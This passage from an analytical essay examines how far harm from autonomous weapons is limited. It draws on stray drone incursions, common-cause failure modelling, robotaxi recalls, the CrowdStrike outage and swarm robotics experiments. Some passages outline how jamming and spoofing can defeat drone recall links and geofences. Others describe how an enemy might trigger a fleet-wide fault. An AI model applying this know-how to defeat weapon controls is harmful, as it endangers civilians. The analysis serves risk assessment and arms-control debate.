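In 2026 dozens of Ukrainian drones strayed into NATO countries, many during attacks on Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) covers three that came down within about 48 hours in March. Another reached Finland a few days later with a warhead that did not explode, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* follows the incidents into May, when NATO first shot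 one down over Estonia. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes the shootdown in more detail.

By the beginning of December, stray Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times and six had fallen there, according to the defence minister's count in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Drones have also strayed into Romania, including one that Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*.

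| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 23 | Varėna district, Lithuania | Drone crashed after flying over Belarus | Military Times |
| March 25 | Krāslava region, Latvia | Drone exploded about ten minutes after radar detected it | Military Times |
| March 25 | Auvere, Estonia | Drone hit a power station's chimney; no injuries or loss of power | Military Times |
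| March 29 | Near Kouvola, Finland | Two drones crashed, at least one of them Ukrainian | Kyiv Independent |
| May | Rēzekne, Latvia | Drone crashed near an oil storage site | Kyiv Independent |
| May 19 | Estonia | NATO jet shot down a drone about 14 minutes after it crossed the border | Global News |
| August 24 | Near Aakre, Estonia | Wreckage turned up; nobody knows when the drone arrived | Daily Baltic |
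| September 1 | Vaslui County, Romania | A resident found a damaged drone during a wave of Russian attacks on Ukraine | Myronyshena |

None of these reports describes a drone that chose its own target. Estonia's defence minister listed route-setting errors among the possible causes, so these drones were probably pre-programmed, like most Shaheds, rather than autonomous or piloted. They are still relevant to geofences because an autonomous weapon with the same navigation could stray in the same way and then search for a target.

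Officials mostly blame Russian jamming and spoofing. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia redirects the drones on purpose, but Military Times found it unclear whether Russia was steering them or merely protecting its ports. The drones also fly up to 1,000 kilometres, so a small error at the start can become a large one.

The errors vary greatly in size. Auvere is less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night, so a fairly small error could have put a drone there. The drone at Varėna came down after an attack on Primorsk, about 700 kilometres away. Inertial drift of one nautical mile an hour cannot explain that distance. Spoofing, damage or a badly wrong route seems more likely.

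Nobody has reported whether any of these drones had a geofence along the NATO border. If one did and Russia was spoofing its position, the fence would probably not have helped, because the drone could have calculated that it was still on the Russian side. The choice of route is a different kind of limit, and Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* quotes an Estonian colonel as saying that his country had advised Ukraine to choose other attack corridors. A route further from the border leaves a margin for error even if the drone's navigation fails, though the colonel did not expect it to prevent every incursion.

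Only a small share of the drones strayed. Forsal reports that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week in late March. At least seven, or about 0.3 percent, are known to have come down in Finland and the Baltic states between March 23 and 31. The true share must be higher, since some drones cross a border and leave again, and others may lie undiscovered. Forsal notes that apart from the one that hit the chimney, the drones fell outside inhabited areas. The damage was light partly by luck, because at least some of the drones carried explosives.

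Air defences caught few of the stray drones. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night on November 11. On November 27, Latvia sent an interceptor drone after another intruder. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military could not say where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

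In a larger incursion on the night of September 9–10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones, many of them decoys, crossed into Poland. Belarus's military said that jamming had sent the drones off course, but Poland called the incursion deliberate, so they may not have been strays. Polish and allied jets shot down some of them. According to Polish press reports, the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki, came from a missile fired by a Polish F-16. As with the Hellcat over California in 1956, the attempt to stop the drones seems to have done more damage than the drones did.

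### When the recall link is jammed

If a weapon has crossed its fence, its operators may still be able to call it back by radio. American test ranges treat losing the radio link as a failure in itself. The Range Commanders Council requires an autonomously piloted vehicle that loses its dedicated termination link to end up within an area that the range has cleared of people.

Weapon designers often want a weapon to finish its attack after it loses contact with its operator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes drones whose autonomy takes over for this purpose when jamming cuts the link. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that does this.

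Both choices make sense for their setting. A single jammer could defeat an attack if every drone abandoned its mission when it lost contact. But if the drones carry on, their operators can't recall them, just when jamming may also be corrupting their position data. An enemy that jams the radio link and spoofs satellite signals at the same time can disable both the recall and the geofence.

How much this matters depends on when the link fails. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses contact one kilometre from a vehicle its pilot has already chosen. It flies on without contact for 36 seconds, much like a fire-and-forget missile, and the main danger is that it switches to the wrong vehicle or that civilians arrive in that time. If the same drone loses contact 20 kilometres out, it flies for 12 minutes without its pilot and may have to find its own target. Wood and colleagues expect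 designers to limit how much autonomy such drones have and when it starts.

One such limit would let a drone that has lost contact attack only the target its pilot had already chosen, and otherwise hold fire. The drone can hold fire without a radio link or knowing its position, but to fly home it must at least know its position. However, the rule runs as software on the drone, and a fault in target recognition could make the drone mistake another vehicle for the one the pilot chose.

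## When does one fault strike a whole fleet?

Drones of the same model usually carry the same software, including any rule that makes them hold fire after losing contact. If 1,000 of them are in the air when a fault appears, they may all attack the wrong vehicles within a few minutes, even if they exchange no data with one another.

### Aggregate damage potential

Scharre uses the term "aggregate damage potential" for the harm that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do if they began to fail. He wants militaries to consider it because a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every identical weapon, and an enemy who can hack one can probably hack the rest.

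A fleet's ammunition limit is the number of weapons in operation multiplied by the number of munitions each carries. A hundred drones with six missiles each can make at most 600 wrong attacks, and 1,000 one-way drones at most 1,000. This limit is physical, but it rises with every weapon the operators launch.

Many small weapons together can do more damage than one big one. The bomber in Scharre's comparison carries 40,000 pounds of bombs. A Shahed-136 has a warhead of about 50 kilograms (110 pounds), so 1,000 of them carry about 110,000 pounds, nearly three times as much.

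Launches on this scale already happen. Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 Russian drones and decoys in one night in September 2025. Most were pre-programmed, but a military that can launch 800 of those could presumably launch 800 autonomous ones.

### People err differently, copies err alike

One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. People are idiosyncratic, and two of them in the same situation may come to quite different conclusions. Copies of one program don't have this variety, so he thinks a fleet of autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe even if each weapon failed less often than one under human control.

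People act more alike when they start from the same wrong information. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot both down, killing 26 people. Both pilots had set out expecting no friendly aircraft ahead. An error like this can affect everyone who attends the same briefing, but any of them may still have doubts and hold fire.

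Suppose a fault puts the same wrong label on 1,000 targets, and a different controller has to approve each attack. If nine in ten controllers spot the mistake, about 100 wrong attacks follow instead of 1,000, and reports of the first few would probably stop some of the others. If all the controllers trust the label, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the British Tornado in 2003, having a different person approve each attack prevents none of them.

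Copies of a program do not always act alike. Two drones that approach a vehicle from different sides see different images, and only one of them may misidentify it. Scharre is right that copies tend to fail together, but the number that fail can vary.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. A reactor has spare cooling pumps in case one fails. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it, and the failures are independent, two particular pumps will both fail once in a million attempts. But spare pumps are little help against a cause that stops all of them. Scharre recounts that at Three Mile Island in 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps.

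Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of these failures and counts an event only if it meets four criteria. Two or more components must fail, or be in a state in which they would have failed if needed. The failures must be close enough in time to put the safety function in doubt. They must share a single cause, and the fault must be in the components themselves, not in outside equipment.

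Analysts have to decide which components could fail together. NRC guidance groups those with similar attributes, such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A thousand drones from one factory, with the same program and target data, clearly form such a group.

The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the rest of its group. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their beta factor is 10 percent, a shared cause makes both fail together about once in 10,000 attempts. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were unrelated.

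*Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual from the software company PTC, explains that in the simplest version of the model, either one component fails alone or the whole group fails. More detailed versions give a separate probability for exactly two failures, exactly three and so on. The simple version overstates the harm if a shared cause usually affects only part of the group.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses beta factors of up to 10 percent for hardware such as sensors and valves. The figure for software should be much higher, because copies of a program do not wear out at different times. Hardly any large fleets of autonomous weapons exist, so there is almost no evidence for estimating this figure for them.

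### A thousand single-shot drones

If an army launches 1,000 one-way drones and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking a wrong target, on average one drone will do so, whatever the cause.

If the faults are independent, the chance of no wrong strikes is 37 percent, the chance of exactly one is also 37 percent, and the chance of two or more is 26 percent. The chance of ten or more is about 1 in 10 million.

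If every fault affects all 1,000 drones, then no drone strikes a wrong target in 999 launches out of 1,000, and all of them do in the other launch. The average is still one wrong strike per launch.

If each of 1,000 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking a wrong target, a beta factor of 10 percent means that a tenth of that chance comes from faults shared by the whole fleet. Each drone then has a 9 in 10,000 chance of a wrong strike from a fault of its own, which causes an average of 0.9 wrong strikes across the fleet. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared fault sends all 1,000 drones to wrong targets, which adds 0.1 to the average.

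| Beta factor | Average wrong strikes per launch | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | About 1 in 10 million | Practically none |
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a beta factor of 1 percent makes ten or more wrong strikes about 100 times as likely as they would be if faults were independent. An army that looks only at the average number of wrong strikes will miss this increase.

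In every row of the table, each drone is still physically limited to a single attack. But the maximum total number of attacks now depends on how many drones are launched, and nothing about the drones themselves keeps the number launched low.

The number of wrong targets within reach also limits the total harm, as it does for a single gun. If the drones hunt radars and only 40 friendly radars are in the area, the fleet could destroy all 40 but no more.

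A clean record is poor evidence against a shared fault. Suppose each drone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a wrong strike per launch, and an army has launched all 1,000 of its drones 100 times without one. If faults were independent, the army should have seen about 100 wrong strikes by then. If every fault were shared across the fleet, the chance of a clean record would be about 90 percent.

Tests have the same problem. If 3,000 drones fly without error over one desert range in one dry week, the army has good evidence that few of them have individual faults. But it has learned little about a fault that appears only in snow or only against a new kind of decoy, because the flights in effect repeated a single test.

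### Defects that every robotaxi carries

Driverless taxis probably provide the best available evidence on large fleets of machines that share software. Waymo has recalled its American fleet several times. In a software recall, the cars usually stay on the road and receive new code.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road and did not come to a full stop. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. One incident led to the recall of so many cars because they ran the same driving software.

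Waymo also recalled nearly 3,900 cars after 13 incidents in April and May in which its cars missed ramp closures or drove into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the regulator again believed every recalled car had the defect. But there was about one incident for every 300 cars.

In these cases all the cars shared a defect, but they did not all fail. A car failed only when it met a flood or a confusing set of cones, and few cars met one at the same time. The simple beta model, in which the whole group fails together, would have greatly overstated how many cars failed.

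Running one program in every car also lets a company correct a fault quickly. Waymo put interim limits on its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident, because it owned all the cars and could reach them remotely. No army could retrain thousands of soldiers in a day, so defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly count this as an advantage. But a remote correction can't reach a drone that is already in the air with its radio link jammed.

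A software fix can also fail across a whole fleet. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a November 2025 software update meant to stop Waymo cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, later reported at least five more violations. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

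The freeway problem also returned. Between October 1 and November 9, 2026, Waymo cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recalls appear to cover all 4,488 cars.

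For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways altogether, which amounts to a geofence. This should work because the fault is not in the cars' navigation.

### When many robotaxis stopped together

A shared weakness causes a mass failure when something triggers it in many machines at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo cars froze mid-ride across the city.

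According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go on. On one day, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the cars left waiting added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

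The company's account doesn't mention any defect in the driving software. The cars all relied on the same source of help, which could not deal with them all at once. Supervisors of autonomous weapons could run into the same problem. Suppose ten supervisors each need 30 seconds to check a target, or 20 targets a minute between them. If a new kind of decoy causes 200 drones to each send a target for checking in the same minute, the last drone waits ten minutes. This is harmless if drones hold fire while they wait, but drones that attack unless somebody stops them would have attacked by then.

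On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). Nobody reported injuries, though videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the cars.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said the Wuhan robotaxi outage was more likely caused by a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central system than by the driving software (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026). If Zhu is right, each car may have worked as designed, and the central system was the common cause.

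Both stoppages were mild because a car that cannot decide what to do can stop. A drone in flight can hold fire but can't stop. Nobody was trying to make the robotaxis fail, whereas an enemy would look for a trigger that worked on every drone of a type, such as a pattern painted on vehicles or a false satellite signal, and could wait to use it until most of the fleet was in the air. Robotaxi records therefore probably understate the risk for weapons.

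Identical aircraft have also failed together without an enemy causing it, as the eight F-22s did at the date line. UNIDIR links accidents in hazardous technology to tight coupling, where events in one part directly affect another. The F-22s did not need to be linked in this way to fail together, but weapons that exchange data can also pass errors to one another.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

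The largest recent example of a shared software fault began on July 19, 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The file made the software read memory outside the area meant for it, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file had hit about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

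The fault crashed almost any Windows computer that received the file and ran the relevant version of the software, without a rare trigger such as a flooded road. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release had an error of its own and passed the file.

Macs and Linux machines that ran CrowdStrike's software were unharmed, and so were Windows computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes. Many customers had chosen to run an older version of the software in case a new one was faulty, but this did not protect them because their choice covered only the program, not its data files. A military would leave the same gap if it tested each new program on a few drones first but sent new target data to all of them at once.

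### What batches, variety and caps can do

Defenders of the limited-harm argument can reply that an army doesn't have to launch 1,000 identical drones at once. It can launch them in waves, give them different programs, release updates in batches or limit how many are in operation. The table applies some of these measures to the 1,000 drones, assuming the worst case, in which every fault affects all drones that run the same program.

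| Measure | Chance of a mass failure | Wrong strikes if it happens | Average per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ten waves of 100, ten minutes apart | 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Two unrelated programs, 500 drones each | 1 in 500 | Usually 500 | 1 |
| Two programs on each drone that must agree | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| No more than 100 drones | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

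The figure for waves assumes that the army learns of the wrong strikes 25 minutes after the first launch. By then three waves have gone, and the army can hold back the other seven. If it learned only after two hours, all ten waves would have gone, and spacing out the launches would have prevented no wrong strikes. Waves therefore help only if somebody is watching the results, which is difficult when the drones strike far behind enemy lines.

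Launching in waves also makes it harder to overwhelm the defences, which is the main reason for launching so many drones. Suppose an air defence can shoot down 80 drones and then needs ten minutes to reload. If all 1,000 drones arrive together, 920 get through, compared with only 200 if they arrive in waves of 100, ten minutes apart. Commanders would be under strong pressure to launch everything at once.

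Splitting a fleet of 1,000 drones between two unrelated programs halves the usual size of a mass failure but makes such a failure twice as likely, so the average number of wrong strikes doesn't change. All 1,000 drones would go wrong only if both programs failed at once, a chance of one in a million. An army that could survive the loss of 500 targets but not 1,000 gains a lot from the split.

In practice, separate programs are seldom completely unrelated. In an experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Targeting programs from two companies may have been trained on the same images of tanks, so a decoy that fools one may well fool the other.

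Two programs are more useful if each drone carries both and attacks only when they agree. If 10 percent of each program's faults also affect the other, the chance of a shared mistake falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The drone would need more computing power and would pass up some genuine targets that only one program recognised.

Releasing updates in batches works well against a fault that affects nearly every machine. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1,000 computers first, it would have seen nearly all of them crash within minutes. The company introduced staged releases for such files after the outage.

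Batches work much less well against faults that need a trigger. The freeway fault of spring 2026 appeared in about one Waymo car in 300 over roughly two months. If the company had tried that software on 100 cars for the same two months, there would have been a 72 percent chance of no incident. One-way drones are even harder to test this way, because robotaxis drive every day, while a one-way drone may sit in a crate for a year and then fly once. The first batch may therefore reveal almost nothing before a war.

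An army at war will also want to update all its drones quickly, because those without the new software may be useless if the enemy changes its jamming.

Capping the number of weapons in operation is the simplest measure and the only one that needs neither good software nor quick feedback. With no more than 100 single-shot drones in operation, no fault can cause more than 100 wrong strikes. But the army also gives up nine-tenths of its firepower.

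After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add robotaxis or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The freeze limited how many cars the next fault could stop, but it did not fix the cause, and it held back companies whose cars had not failed. After an industry-wide safety review, officials began issuing licences again in some cities in July. Apollo Go also brought its cars back to Wuhan in stages, starting in the outer districts, where traffic is lighter, as FintecDaily (2026) reported.

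Waymo's fleet, by contrast, kept growing. Its November recalls covered about 18 percent more cars than the flood recall in spring. Each car may have been no more dangerous than before, but the next shared fault could affect about 18 percent more cars.

A cap on weapons is an imposed limit, because commanders can lift it. They will be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when they have the most drones ready and the least time to check them. The cap also has to cover all drones that run the same program, whatever their model. Drone makers can buy the same targeting module from one supplier, so five different-looking models may share one program. If an army allowed 200 drones of each model in the air, a fault in that module could send all 1,000 to the wrong targets.

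## Does linking weapons into a swarm remove the limits or add new ones?

Linking drones into a swarm adds no munitions or battery power. But because the drones exchange data and coordinate their attacks, linking them affects how many attacks one mistake can misdirect and how quickly people can call off the rest. A shared fault could send 1,000 drones to the wrong targets even if they never exchanged data.

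### How one mistake spreads

Suppose 100 single-shot drones are searching for missile launchers, ten in each of ten districts. One has a damaged camera and mistakes 30 delivery vans in its district for launchers. If the drones are not linked, it hits one van and destroys itself.

If the ten drones in that district share reports and act on them without checking, they can hit ten vans. If all 100 drones share reports and the software sends them wherever targets remain, they can hit all 30 vans. The link leaves the total number of possible attacks at 100, but it lets a single faulty drone trigger attacks with the whole group's munitions.

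Batteries still limit how far the drones in a swarm can travel. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has ten minutes of power left can go about 17 kilometres, so drones in distant districts may not arrive.

Relays let reports and orders travel farther. Small drones usually need a fairly direct radio path, which hills and the curve of the Earth block. Five drones relaying signals at ten-kilometre intervals add 50 kilometres. Russia's Kub-10ME, a loitering munition with a claimed range of more than 100 kilometres, is meant to work with a scout drone that finds targets and relays signals, according to UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* (2026). The figures come from the manufacturer, and no independent source has confirmed them.

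A relay doesn't give a drone more fuel, and it can carry a recall order as easily as a false report. But a single chain of relays is fragile. If each of five links works 95 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 77 percent of the time.

Weapons can also share a mistake without communicating with one another, if they all take their targets from one system. *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that Russia is building a new military branch for unmanned systems around a single digital network. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade came from one wrong identification and involved one bomber, but a shared targeting system could send the same wrong target to every weapon within range. Giving the drones different software would not help, because each program would be working correctly on bad data.

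A shared system also lets staff delete a bad entry once for everybody, and it can collect evidence of mistakes. Ukraine's defence ministry says its DELTA system holds video of every drone strike and that a government body, Brave1, checks the results, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026). The checks mainly confirm hits, for which soldiers earn points they can exchange for equipment. To find mistakes, reviewers would have to look for wrong strikes as carefully as they count successful ones.

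### Recall, cross-checks and votes

A link makes it much faster to stop many weapons. Suppose ten operators have to recall 1,000 drones one at a time and each order takes five seconds. The last drone gets its order after more than eight minutes, by which time many will have attacked. One broadcast to a linked swarm takes seconds. Jamming can block the broadcast, as it can any recall. An enemy who forged the order could ground the whole swarm, which gives designers a reason to make it hard to send.

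Members of a swarm can also check one another's positions. If a drone's satellite receiver places it five kilometres from a neighbour, but their radios measure a distance of 500 metres, one of the positions is wrong. This check would help a geofence when one receiver fails. It would not help if a spoofer shifted every drone's position by the same amount, because the distances between them would still match.

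The best argument for linking weapons is that several drones can look at a target before any of them attacks. Suppose each drone mistakes a given van for a launcher one time in 100 and recognises a real launcher nine times in ten. The table compares four rules for a group of three drones. The last column assumes the drones miss real launchers independently.

| Rule | Van attacked, mistakes unrelated | Van attacked, 10% of mistakes shared | Van attacked, all mistakes shared | Real launchers attacked |
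|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone decides alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| Any one of three is enough | 1 in 34 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 100 | 99.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| All three must agree | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 73% |

If the drones' mistakes are unrelated, requiring two of the three to agree makes a wrong attack 34 times less likely than leaving the decision to one drone, and the group also finds more real launchers. If one mistake in ten is shared, a wrong attack is only about eight times less likely. If all three drones always make the same mistakes, the vote doesn't make wrong attacks any less likely.

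If one report is enough to launch an attack, a swarm is about three times as likely as a single drone to hit the van, unless the drones all make the same mistakes. The swarm may also send several drones. Commanders might still prefer this rule because the swarm would miss almost no real launchers.

### Experiments with faulty robots

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield used small wheeled robots to test how a faulty member affects the rest of a swarm. They challenged the assumption that swarms are robust simply because they have many members. Their ten robots had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon.

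Each robot could detect only whether the beacon was visible or hidden behind other robots, not which direction it was in. Those that could see it kept slightly further from their neighbours, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The method needed at least five robots to work.

The researchers then made a robot fail completely in some runs. In others, only its motors failed, so it stood still but kept signalling. They measured how long the rest of the swarm took to leave the failed robot behind, averaged over ten runs for each case.

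| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (the time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

The other robots steered round a dead robot as they would any obstacle. But the robot with failed motors still signalled like a healthy one, so the others tried to stay close to it, and it held them back.

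Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that larger swarms would cope worse with failed robots. Their swarm's width grew with the square root of the number of robots and its speed fell by the same factor, so the time needed to leave a failed robot behind grew in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds for each. A swarm of 40 would need almost an hour. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, between four and five of the 40 would fail in that time. The model assumes that the swarm can cope with four, so its chance of success is about 50 percent. If the robots lasted 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 would succeed 90 percent of the time.

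These figures for larger swarms are extrapolated from ten robots, and a drone swarm would use different rules. Defenders of the limited-harm argument can also point out that the faulty robots made the swarm slower, not more dangerous. But an armed swarm that stalled over a town would be more dangerous than one that stalled over open country, where it would run out of battery and come down.

Partly failed robots that influence others are still a problem, and *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), a paper on predicting faults in robot swarms, cites them as a reason to build in active fault handling. Robots that fail completely are easier to deal with. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), real robots replaced a failed member, including the one directing the group. In simulations with 65 robots, the swarm reorganised itself after heavy losses in every trial. This makes a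 swarm harder to stop, because shooting down the lead drone would not end the attack.

A swarm member that sends false information may do more harm than one that stops moving. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) found that Byzantine robots, which deviate from their designers' intentions because of a fault or sabotage, can make agreement impossible under classical methods. The effect in a weapon swarm would depend on whether the drones hold fire or attack separately when they can't agree.

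Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a remedy on 24 real robots. The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share was white, which was 25 percent. Up to nine robots were faulty and always reported zero.

Each robot had to deposit 40 digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program running on all the robots compared the estimate with the group's current figure. If the two were close, the robot got its tokens back with a bonus, and if not, it lost them. The faulty robots soon ran out of tokens and could no longer affect the result. A blockchain, a shared record that every robot kept and checked, prevented any robot from altering the accounts.

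With nine faulty robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average would have been off by about nine points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below three points. The larger swarms took longer to agree, but less than twice as long. The researchers ran each real-robot test only five times, and the task was far simpler than telling a soldier from a farmer.

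Outvoting faulty robots fails if more than half of them are faulty. A fault in shared software, or a decoy that fools every copy of a program, could easily make the majority wrong. The method therefore works best when a part breaks or an enemy hacks a few drones.

The system could also penalise honest robots. In one simulated run, two healthy robots ended up with far fewer tokens than the others because their early estimates were inaccurate. Similarly, a drone with the only clear view of a school bus might be outvoted by nine drones that saw it through smoke. Requiring unanimous agreement would prevent this, but the swarm would miss more real targets.

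The blockchain was also slow, adding a new block of data at most once every 15 seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving urgent decisions to individual robots and using the shared record for safety-critical ones, but a decision to attack is usually both urgent and safety-critical.

### What forces had in the field in late 2026

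In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, defines a true swarm as drones that communicate and collaborate. By his account, Israel first used one in combat in May 2021, made up of an unknown number of small drones carrying a mix of sensors and weapons. He notes that a swarm doesn't have to be autonomous, but that nobody could control 10,000 drones without help from AI.

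The largest attacks in Ukraine do not clearly meet his definition. Russia launched 1,560 drones in 24 hours on May 13 and 14, 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile* (2026). President Zelensky said that Ukraine intercepted 94 percent of them, which would leave about 94 drones that were not intercepted. Drones launched together can overwhelm air defences without exchanging any data, so the size of a raid is weak evidence of whether it was a swarm.

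More of the drones can now choose their own targets. The Geran-4, a jet-powered successor to the Shahed, can recognise and follow a ground target in the last part of its flight, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості* (2026). Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on December 2 and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Military analyst Rob Lee said automatic target recognition still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

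Activists were more cautious about the extent of such weapons' use. They said in a November Associated Press report, carried by WFTV (2026), that forces had used independently striking drones in some conflict zones but had not rolled them out widely. The report appeared before the December attack on Kyiv and gave no number to separate limited use from a widespread rollout.

Ukraine now uses software to control groups of cargo drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how an operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for the whole group. The drones fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes control of each one only in the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The software does not choose targets, but a similar system could direct armed drones, and one wrongly marked area would then send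 the whole group to the wrong place.

The evidence from late 2026 therefore shows mass launches, some drones that choose targets at the end of their flight, and central control of unarmed groups. It doesn't show large armed swarms that find targets, divide them up and attack them together, though armies would have good reason to keep such a swarm secret.

### Production and procurement

Most of the available figures come from governments at war, or from their officials, and they count different things.

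| Country | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million | Zelensky, July 2026 |
| Ukraine | 8 to 9 million small piloted attack drones in 2026 | Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament |
| Russia | About 5,800 long-range Geran drones a month in August 2026 | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Russia | More than 100,000 drones on order for 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence |
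| United States | An additional order for 1,320 Ukrainian attack drones | Pentagon contract, 2026 |
| China | No official figure for military drones | |

Zelensky's figure appears in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Firsov's estimate and the American order are in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). A pilot steers a first-person view (FPV) drone through its camera, so most of these drones are not autonomous weapons.

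The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports an increase in deliveries, although its headline refers to production. The ministry's wording in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) suggests that this increase, to almost 3.7 times the earlier volume, was in FPV drones.

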